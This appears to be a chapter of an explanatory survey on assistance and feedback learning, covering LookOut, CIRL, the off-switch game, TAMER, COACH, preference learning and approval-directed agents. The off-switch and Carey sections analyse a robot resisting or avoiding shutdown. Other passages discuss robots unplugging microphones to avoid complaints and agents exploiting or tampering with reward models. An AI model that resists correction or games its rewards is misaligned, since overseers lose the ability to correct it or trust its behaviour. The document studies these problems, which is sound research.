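Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal in question, here scheduling something. LookOut can act or wait, and she either has the goal or does not, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. The expected values are:

value of acting = *p* × u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, no goal)

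value of waiting = *p* × u(no act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(no act, no goal)

Acting becomes the better choice at the probability *p*\* where the two values are equal. Solving for it gives

*p*\* = [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / {[u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)]}

The threshold is the harm done by an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is one half.

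LookOut can also ask the user what she wants, which adds two more utilities. The following values are invented:

| | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting scores 0.4 when she wants to schedule, because she can still open the calendar herself. Without the option of asking, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.63. On a large screen an unwanted calendar window is less annoying, and if its utility rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.45. If the user is in a hurry, having to open the calendar herself is worse, and lowering the utility of waiting from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the original threshold to 0.53.

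Asking is worth 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), which is more than waiting when *p* is above 0.43 and less than acting when *p* is above 0.78. LookOut should therefore wait below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. At *p* = 0.6, for example, acting is worth 0.6, waiting 0.64 and asking 0.76.

The middle range, where asking is best, can disappear. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question becomes more of a nuisance, the utilities of asking might fall to 0.6 and 0.4. At every value of *p*, either acting or waiting is then better than asking, so the software should never ask, however unsure it is.

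LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that choosing a threshold also implicitly chooses utilities. This is a small case of narrow value learning, since the user can move a slider until the program stops bothering her without stating how much she minds being interrupted.

The rule works only if *p* is accurate, and LookOut's training data could have made it too high. Half of the training messages concerned scheduling. If only one in ten of a user's real messages did, and no one corrected for the difference, a message to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.8 would have a true probability of about 0.31. LookOut would then act when it should have waited. It kept learning from each user's behavior, which should have reduced such errors over time, but Horvitz reported no measurements of how often it guessed right.

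### Helping over many steps

LookOut makes a separate decision about each message, whereas a household robot has to help with tasks that take many steps. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed a general model for such tasks. Fern and colleagues had presented a first version in 2007. At the start of a task, the user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. It tries to maximize the total reward from the user's point of view.

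The assistant has to use the whole history, because an early action may be the best clue to the goal. If the user takes out flour and eggs and then answers the door, the flour and eggs still indicate what she is cooking. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, which means, roughly, that no practical method is likely to solve every case. However, the proof relies on odd cases in which the user's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

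They therefore studied a simpler version in which the assistant offers to help with one next step at a time. If the offer suits the user's goal, she accepts it and gains a bonus of 1. Otherwise she carries on without penalty. The simple policy of always offering the help she is most likely to want next works well. When this guess is wrong, what she does instead rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. With eight equally likely folders, the assistant can therefore be expected to miss at most three more bonuses than one told the right folder at the start. With 1,000 folders, the limit is about ten.

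The resulting assistants substantially reduced users' work in two game-like environments with human participants and in a program for navigating folders. But the guarantee of few missed bonuses assumes that unhelpful offers do no harm, and the Lumière experiments had shown that they do. A user loses time when she stops to consider a tip about charts, and she may lose more by following it.

### A robot that does not know its goal

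In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues developed the assistance model into a proposal for aligning AI systems with people. They pointed out that a robot that used inverse reinforcement learning and adopted a person's reward function might end up wanting coffee in the morning, when it should want the person to get coffee. Their robot therefore always aims to maximize the person's reward but is uncertain what that reward is.

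They described the situation as a two-player game. The human knows a set of numbers, θ, that determines the reward function, and the robot has only a probability distribution over θ. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward. Fern and colleagues model the human as part of the environment, with fixed habits for the assistant to predict. In the game, the human also takes the robot into account when choosing her actions, which gives her a reason to teach it.

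One of their examples shows why. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items first, while the robot watches. The robot can then make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as her best effort concludes only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

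Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this with a simulated robot on a grid. The robot did better after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after demonstrations that simply maximized reward. Algorithms gave both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment shows that such teaching helps the robot, but not that people would teach this way. Cakmak's observation that people do not understand how robots learn suggests that many would not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it infeasible to program both players to follow an agreed strategy.

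The game also keeps θ fixed. The human may reveal her preferences gradually, but she never changes them, so the model covers neither the long-term drift that concerned Shah nor the experts who sorted web pages differently after four weeks.

### The off switch

The kitchen robot had an incentive to unplug its microphone because it treated its current estimate of the reward as its goal, and a complaint could change that estimate. A robot that aims to satisfy the family, and knows that it may have misjudged what they want, has a reason to listen. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this argument precise.

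The robot has three options. It can carry out an action at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot is considering throwing out everything at the back of the refrigerator. It gives a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the family and a 40% chance that it is worth −12, because someone wanted the leftovers. Acting at once is worth

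0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If the robot asks someone who always decides correctly, she allows the good clear-out and stops the bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The gain of 4.8 is exactly the expected loss that she prevents. If she decides wrongly 20% of the time, she allows only 80% of the good clear-outs and lets through 20% of the bad ones:

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4.8 = 3.84

Deferring is still much better than acting, and it stays better until her error rate reaches about 44%.

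Waiting helps only because the human's decision carries information about what the action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would halve the value of acting, from 1.2 to 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

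With a human who errs 20% of the time, the robot's decision closely resembles LookOut's. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the clear-out is good. With the same values of +10 and −12, the robot does best to switch itself off when *p* is below 0.23, ask when it is between 0.23 and 0.83, and act without asking when it is above 0.83. But the robot calculates the value of asking from how well it expects the human to decide, whereas in LookOut a designer or user enters that value.

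For a more general case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a bell-shaped distribution over the action's value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and derived

incentive to defer = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here *r* measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its real value rises, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain or the human has good judgment, and less when it has a strong opinion and she often overrules it. The human in this model makes more mistakes when little is at stake, which is more realistic than a constant 20% error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) still considered these assumptions unrealistic and extended the analysis to any distribution of values and any pattern of human error, in which case the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

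### When the robot is sure, or wrong

In the formula, σ shrinks as the robot learns what people want, and so does its reason to defer. This is an objection to the whole approach, and Arbital, a website on AI alignment, calls it the "problem of fully updated deference". In the refrigerator example, a robot that is 95% sure the clear-out is good will not ask someone who errs 20% of the time, because it expects 8.9 from acting and only 7.48 from asking.

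One reply is that a robot in this position often shouldn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. If the robot's judgment really is better, deferring to people only adds their mistakes. But people want an off switch mainly for a robot that is confident but wrong, and that robot would make the same calculation as one whose confidence is justified.

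Designers could try to prevent this by keeping the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also acknowledged that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

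Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that we shouldn't rely on a robot's uncertainty being accurate, because the program that represents it may contain mistakes. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, while a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it and however much it learns about θ.

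The error does damage only when θ is 1. The formula is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and the robot then loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the robot chooses perfectly in every other case, the average result is about −1. Adding an off switch does not help. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty formula values the risky action above 0 whether θ is 0 or 1, so the robot has no incentive to obey an order to shut down. The order gives the robot information about θ, but the mistake is in the part of the program that turns θ into a reward, which the robot treats as certain.

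Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The human can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. This yields a value of 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the others, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the switch if it finds a way to. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it works properly. If the robot is instead made indifferent to shutdown, the outcome depends on minor details, such as whether it has a slightly better use for the switch's parts.

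A defender could answer that the robot should also be uncertain about its formula. Carey replied that nobody can compute with every possible mistake in every possible model, so designers have to use approximations, which introduce their own mistakes. He also discussed a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps while checking whether its model predicts the human's instructions. This check can catch some faulty models, but the robot remains incorrigible when the check misses an error.

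I find Carey's objection convincing in the case where people most need an off switch, when everything else has failed.

The theorems show that a robot that is uncertain in the right way has no need to resist correction. An independent shutdown mechanism is still necessary, because a programming mistake can remove the uncertainty the theorems depend on.

### The price of a question

The documented source of these robot models is the work of Fern and colleagues. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats their hidden-goal model as a special case of its own model, and *The Off-Switch Game* credits them with the type of cooperative objective it uses. Neither paper cites Horvitz. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) continues this line of work by studying how to assist people of limited rationality, and it cites both Fern and colleagues and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

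LookOut's thresholds closely resemble the robot's, which a common source in decision theory could explain as well as direct influence could. Free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average, according to a standard theorem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their result exactly analogous to it. The Lumière team had experimented with related calculations early in their project to decide which facts about a user were worth the effort of finding out.

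The two lines of work treat the burden of asking differently. In the off-switch game, proposing an action and waiting for an answer loses no utility. Horvitz subtracted utility for every question, and subtracted more when the user was busy. In the refrigerator example, where the human errs 20% of the time, deferring beats acting by 2.64, so the robot should stop asking if a question lowers the family's utility by more than that.

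The reactions of Cakmak's participants to constant questions suggest that the human's error rate may also depend on how often the robot asks. She may be unable to see what is in the containers at the back of the refrigerator, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyzes the game when the players can't see everything. If constant questions about things she can't check raised her error rate from 20% to 45%, the robot would do slightly better to clear out the refrigerator without asking.

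## Teaching agents by reward and comparison

Human reward is a stream of positive and negative signals that a person gives an agent while watching it act. For example, instead of interrupting someone to ask before clearing out the refrigerator, a robot could act and let people respond when they care to, with one button for praise and another for criticism. The person giving reward needs no technical knowledge and doesn't have to be able to do the task herself.

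Designers then have to decide how the agent should interpret a button press. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, like points in a game. But a person who presses "good" may only mean that the last action was right, or that the agent is improving. An agent that treats these presses as points may learn behavior the person didn't intend to teach.

### Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen

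Cobot was a program that controlled its own character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community whose members met in the rooms of an imaginary mansion. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes how members trained it. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with a typed command. Cobot also counted gestures users already exchanged, treating a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment. It learned from each user separately and combined the results for whoever was in the room, so that a few keen trainers could not take over its behavior.

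In five months, 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments. Cobot learned to match the preferences of users who had clear ones. Isbell and colleagues found that average reward, the usual measure of a reinforcement learner, was inadequate for Cobot, partly because users got bored with actions they had once enjoyed. Satisfied users also tended to stop giving feedback. Suppose ten users like a certain joke and one dislikes it. If they all respond, with +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment, the average is 0.82. If the ten then stop responding without changing their minds, while the eleventh keeps punishing the joke, the average of the new feedback drops to −1.

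Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal looked more closely at the trainers in studies published between 2006 and 2008. In their game, Sophie's Kitchen, people used rewards to teach a simulated character to bake a cake. The character used standard reinforcement learning to maximize its total reward. Trainers praised it more than they punished it, and also used rewards to guide its next action. For example, a trainer might give a reward when the character faced the mixing bowl, hoping it would pick the bowl up. But a standard learner credits a reward to what it has already done, so the character would learn to face the bowl.

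### When praise is worth more than the goal

Generous praise can teach a reward-maximizing agent to avoid finishing its task. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to walk along a path to a door. She gives +1 for each step on the path and +5 for reaching the door, which ends the session. The dog has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each reward counts for 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later. A route with two steps on the path and then the door is worth

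1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95

Circling on the path forever is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The dog therefore does best by never going in. A bigger treat at the door would solve the problem only if it were worth more than 10, the value of the future praise the dog gives up by going in. A less patient dog, with a discount factor of 0.5, would go in, because walking to the door is worth 2.75 and circling only 2.

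Real trainers create such loops. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people online to train virtual dogs to go into a house by staying on a path and out of a garden. Each person watched dogs make every possible move on a small map, one at a time, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). They then added up each person's responses around a loop that went up the path and back to the start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20. A dog that maximized reward would have kept walking through the garden to collect the rewards on the path again.

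When asked, 92% of the trainers said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they had not assumed that dogs live only in the moment. In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Its movements followed a script in which it gradually improved, and on the last day it walked the loop. The total was still positive for 24 of the 37 people.

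Ho and colleagues concluded that most people use rewards to comment on whether an action was correct. The loop does not harm a learner that interprets rewards this way, because such a learner tries to act correctly and gains nothing from being told again that it did. They developed this view in a later article, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

But the comments were not always accurate. When the researchers grouped the 39 people by their patterns of feedback, 17 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, but another 17 praised the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A learner that took this praise as a comment would conclude that both directions were correct. Only one person gave feedback suited to a reward-maximizing dog. None of the dogs learned anything, so the experiments show how people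 teach but not which algorithm would learn the most from them.

### TAMER

Several years before the dog experiments, Peter Stone, who had also worked on Cobot, and Bradley Knox built an agent that treated human reward as a judgment of its latest action. Their 2009 paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, called the method TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement".

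They reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. If she presses "good" when a piece lands in Tetris, she has considered the gaps it leaves for later pieces. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up future rewards. It can learn to predict her response to each action and choose the action with the best predicted response.

Let H(*s*, *a*) be the signal that the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*. TAMER keeps an estimate of this function. When a signal *h* arrives, the agent calculates

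error = *h* − estimated H(*s*, *a*)

and adjusts the estimate to make the error smaller. It then observes the new situation, estimates H for every available action, and takes the action with the highest value. This rule closely resembles the one Christiano proposed for approval-directed agents five years later.

If no signal arrives, TAMER leaves its estimate unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied with the agent's behavior. An agent that always takes the action with the best prediction can still escape bad habits, because the trainer can keep criticizing a bad action until its estimate falls below that of another, which the agent then tries. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer does not know about.

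In fast games the agent must also work out which action a signal refers to. Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, faster than people can respond. They assumed that each signal referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with all moments in that interval equally likely, and TAMER divided the credit among recent steps accordingly. If the trainer presses the button just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

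Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. Programs that learned without a trainer, whose results Knox and Stone took from earlier papers, had cleared five lines or fewer at that stage. Some of these programs did much better with far more practice, including a genetic algorithm that cleared over 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

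The results in Mountain Car were less dramatic. Agents trained by 19 people did better than a standard learner for about five episodes, before a well-tuned version of that learner caught up. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the others. Like Crayons, TAMER quickly gave non-specialists a decent result, but an agent that copies a person's judgments is limited by how well that person understands the game.

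### How far ahead the agent should look

TAMER in effect uses a discount factor of zero, so it cannot fall into the reward loop, but it also can't learn on its own that the path leads to a door. If the trainer praises every step on the path equally, the agent won't learn to prefer going forward, so she has to judge each step by where it leads.

In later work, Knox and Stone studied which discount factors suit human reward. In tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, low ones worked best, because people praised generously and a far-sighted agent tended to put off finishing to collect more praise. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) wrote that far-sighted algorithms are easier on the trainer when they work but harder to design, and that TAMER was still better at many complex tasks at the time.

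Designers can make a far-sighted agent more willing to finish by changing what happens at the end. Suppose the dog returns to the start of the path after reaching the door and can earn the same rewards again. Each trip takes three steps and is worth 5.95, so a dog that keeps making trips earns

5.95 / (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 22

which is more than twice the value of circling. The trainer has not changed her feedback at all. The dog now goes to the door because doing so no longer cuts off its rewards.

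### Praise for getting better

TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation always deserves the same signal. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested it with another virtual dog.

Online participants had to train the dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares. For two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight across the forbidden squares, an "alright" dog took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants gave feedback from −50 to +50, and the researchers compared the feedback on the first step of this last walk. Whether participants praised or criticized that step depended on what the dog had done before. The average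 was +9.8 from those who had been training the bad dog, −18.3 from those with the alright dog, and −10.8 from those with the good dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed treating feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior. In symbols,

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here Q is the expected long-term reward from taking action *a* and then behaving as usual, while V is the expected long-term reward from behaving as usual. Suppose crossing the forbidden squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that usually crosses the squares, but 6 − 10, or −4, for a dog that usually takes the shortest permitted route.

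The signs of the advantage match the feedback to the bad and good dogs, but not to the alright dog, which received −18.3 even though a dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of 0. These trainers seem to have judged the dog partly by the task they had been given, getting there as fast as possible. The study shows that feedback depends on the agent's current behavior, but not that it equals the advantage.

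Their algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy and π(*s*, *a*) for the probability of the action, then

change in θ = step size × feedback × (gradient of π(*s*, *a*)) / π(*s*, *a*)

The gradient is the direction to move θ to make the action more probable. Dividing by π compensates for common actions getting feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, this rule settles on a policy that no small change would improve. To give exactly that feedback, a trainer would need to see the agent's policy directly, so in practice she estimates it by watching the agent.

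Under advantage feedback, an agent that behaves as usual receives zero on average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this to prove that a later variant of COACH converges, since feedback on later actions averages to zero and so does not distort the credit for earlier ones. Advantage feedback would also prevent the reward loop, because a dog that circles out of habit would gain nothing from another lap. But the people who trained a dog over eight days gave feedback that only partly fit this pattern. They gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, but still praised correct steps on days when it made no mistakes.

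### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH learned five behaviors in less than two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball. The other two were going to a cylinder and going back and forth between the cylinder and the ball. The trainer used a technique from animal training to teach the robot to go to the cylinder. She first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and rewarded the whole sequence.

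TAMER learned only the three simple behaviors and tended to forget things it had already learned. Suppose the trainer has rapidly pressed the button many times while the robot was staying still, so that TAMER's estimate is 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. She then gives the robot a single +1 for staying. TAMER treats this as evidence that staying deserves only 1. If it moves its estimate halfway, to 2.5, staying now ranks below moving forward, so her praise for staying makes the robot drive off. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a situation in which this happened consistently. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

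This is a flaw in the version of TAMER they used, but the comparison was small. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew which teaching strategies COACH was designed to support, and the researchers did not measure how often each method succeeded. They also had to choose how far back in time to apply each signal, which needs adjusting to the task and the trainer even with a two-button interface. COACH used a delay of about 0.2 seconds on the robot, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combined COACH with larger neural networks, reports success with a delay of just over one second.

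### Comparing two clips

TAMER and COACH need a person to watch while the agent learns. This is practical for a robot that learns in two minutes, but a program learning an Atari game may need thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short clips of an agent's behavior, trained a model to predict which clip people would prefer, and used this model to reward the agent during the rest of its practice. Training on people's comparisons has since become a standard step in developing chatbots such as ChatGPT.

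Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had already taken the same basic approach to learning from comparisons in *APRIL* (2012), where people compared an agent's complete runs at small tasks. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons of shorter segments, made by a simulated human. Fern also worked on the household assistant that has to infer its user's goal.

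Comparisons avoid one difficulty with buttons, since the person doesn't have to decide how much praise an action deserves or keep to the same scale over a long session. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their clips lasted one or two seconds, and people usually answered in three to five seconds. A person could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that she couldn't compare them, in which case the system discarded the pair.

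The reward model gives every step in a clip a number. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals for two clips, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. If the totals are 2 and 1, P is about 0.73. The model is trained to reduce a loss, which is −log P when she prefers the first clip and −log(1 − P) when she prefers the second. In this example the loss is 0.31 if her choice matches the model's prediction and 1.31 if it doesn't, so a mismatch changes the model more.

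People sometimes click on the wrong clip. If the two clips' totals differ by 10, the formula gives such a mistake almost no probability, and a single one produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which reduces that loss to 3.

Comparisons also leave something undetermined. Subtracting 2 from the reward for every step lowers the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, and the predictions stay the same. With the dog, this would change the rewards to −1 for a step on the path and +3 for the door. Circling would then be worth −10, while the walk to the door would be worth

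−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 3 = 0.53

The same answers therefore fit both a dog that circles forever and one that goes inside. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem by removing endings that depended on the agent's behavior. If an agent can't end the session early, adding a constant to every reward doesn't favor one policy over another. Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for the removal, saying the endings would have revealed information about the task.

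### What a few thousand answers could teach

With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven Atari games. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

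People's answers usually worked as well as, or somewhat worse than, answers from a program that consulted the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, they helped more than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. The 2021 review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* calls the results with human preferences mixed.

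The method was more impressive on tasks that had no reward function. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. None of them could have demonstrated a backflip with that body, and it is hard to see how they would have written a formula for one, but the method only required them to recognize a good attempt.

The system also chose which clips to show. It trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and selected the pairs on which their predictions disagreed most. This is a form of active learning, but on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

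Another experiment tested whether the questions had to continue during training. In one version of the system, all the comparisons came from the beginning, when the agent was still clumsy, and the agent sometimes learned bizarre behavior. In Pong, which resembles table tennis, the reward model learned only part of the goal, so the agent avoided losing points but did not try to score, and the same rally could go on forever.

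The answers in this test came from the program that knew the true score, so human error cannot explain the result. The early clips did not show the situations a more skilled agent would reach. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

This supports Shah's case for continuing feedback, but for a different reason from the one he emphasized. Shah was concerned that people's wishes would change over time. The goal of Pong stayed the same, but new feedback was necessary because the agent's behavior had changed. A family whose wishes never changed might therefore still need to keep correcting its robot as the robot became more capable.

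### Reward modeling as a plan for alignment

Leike and colleagues made this kind of training the basis of their research agenda in November 2018. One advantage they saw in a learned reward model was that it separates the agent's objective from its skill. If the agent behaves strangely, its designers can check whether the reward model misrepresents the user's wishes or the agent has failed to learn from a good model.

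The agenda assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, people can evaluate a result more easily than they can produce it. The backflip fits the second assumption well, but the chemical plant fits it only if the overseer has help, which recursive reward modeling is supposed to provide. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate as one assistant helped to train the next.

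The assumption about evaluation also explains why Leike and colleagues wanted people to judge outcomes rather than actions. Feedback like that used by TAMER and COACH requires the user to know roughly what good behavior looks like at each step, which makes it difficult for an agent to become much better than the user. A person judging outcomes can leave the method to the agent. Leike and colleagues gave the example of Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo. No human would have recommended the move, and a trainer giving feedback at each step would probably have punished it, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor.

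But an agent with that much freedom can also find ways to get a high reward without doing what the user wants. The agenda describes an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating a reward model and trained a new Atari agent on it. The model's predicted reward kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted. If feedback continues, the user can notice such behavior and correct the model, but only after it has happened. Leike and colleagues wanted ways to give feedback on dangerous actions before an agent tried them. They called the exploitation of faulty rewards possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

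An agent might also interfere with the system that produces its rewards. To prevent this, Leike and colleagues suggest having the agent evaluate future outcomes with its current reward model, so that it gains nothing by changing the model to give itself a higher score. This would not have stopped the kitchen robot from unplugging its microphone, because the robot already evaluated its plans this way. Leike and colleagues also list interference with the user's feedback as a danger, but this suggestion doesn't prevent it.

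### The citation record

The two alignment papers credit much of this earlier research. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and his coauthors, and that their way of collecting feedback closely followed Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They cited TAMER and COACH as experiments with real human feedback, but noted that those algorithms were less similar to their own. They also described their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can communicate only by stating preferences.

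Leike and colleagues cited TAMER, COACH and Akrour's work in a survey of the ways people can communicate what they want. Citing Thomaz and Breazeal as well as MacGlashan and colleagues, they also wrote that people generally do poorly when they train agents with numerical rewards, partly because the rewards they give depend on the agent's current policy. From this they concluded that algorithms should eventually learn to adapt to the way people give feedback.

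The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues does not cite Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen, Crayons, Lumière or LookOut. It does cite Knox and Stone, who cited Cobot as evidence that a trainer's standards change over time.

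## The approval-directed agent of 2014

Two and a half years before he published the experiments with Atari games, Christiano proposed another way to use human judgment. His essay, dated 1 December 2014, is now available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Most people who worried about AI safety at the time imagined machines that pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to humans. Christiano wanted an agent that doesn't choose its actions to advance a goal.

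The essay describes a human named Hugh, whom Christiano called the overseer, and an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, because Arthur acts on these predictions.

Suppose Arthur is the kitchen robot at nine in the evening. It predicts that Hugh would rate washing the pans now at 0.3, leaving them until morning at 0.8, and unplugging the microphone so that nobody can complain about the noise at 0, so it leaves the pans. The robot in Shah's problem unplugged its microphone because that led to more washed plates. Arthur isn't trying to maximize the total number of washed plates, or even total future approval, so it has no reason to unplug the microphone unless Hugh would approve of that.

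### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Hugh can still care about consequences, and Christiano advised him to rate one action above another if he expects it to turn out better. But the rating depends on Hugh's forecast, even where Arthur could make a better one. A goal-directed chess program looks for the move most likely to win, while Arthur looks for the move Hugh would consider best. If giving up the queen would win in twelve moves, but Hugh wouldn't see the win even after studying the board for an afternoon, Arthur keeps the queen.

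In a discussion of the essay, one reader objected that people approve of actions only as steps toward some goal, so Christiano had just moved the problem of human values somewhere else. Christiano agreed that Hugh must reason about his goals, and replied that he meant to move the problem into Arthur's predictions. This is useful because Hugh can check a prediction about his rating by giving the rating, whereas nobody can check a utility function against situations that have not yet arisen.

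Judging an action also takes less knowledge than judging an outcome. About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argued that people would have to become radically wiser before they could evaluate a future spanning billions of years, but that they need to know only what an AI knows to judge its actions well enough to guide it. In his example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and its evidence makes box A 70% likely. An overseer with the same evidence and enough time to think will also favor A, so predicting the overseer's opinion leads to the same choice as predicting where the diamond is. An overseer with less evidence might favor B, and the AI would then choose B even though its own evidence favored A.

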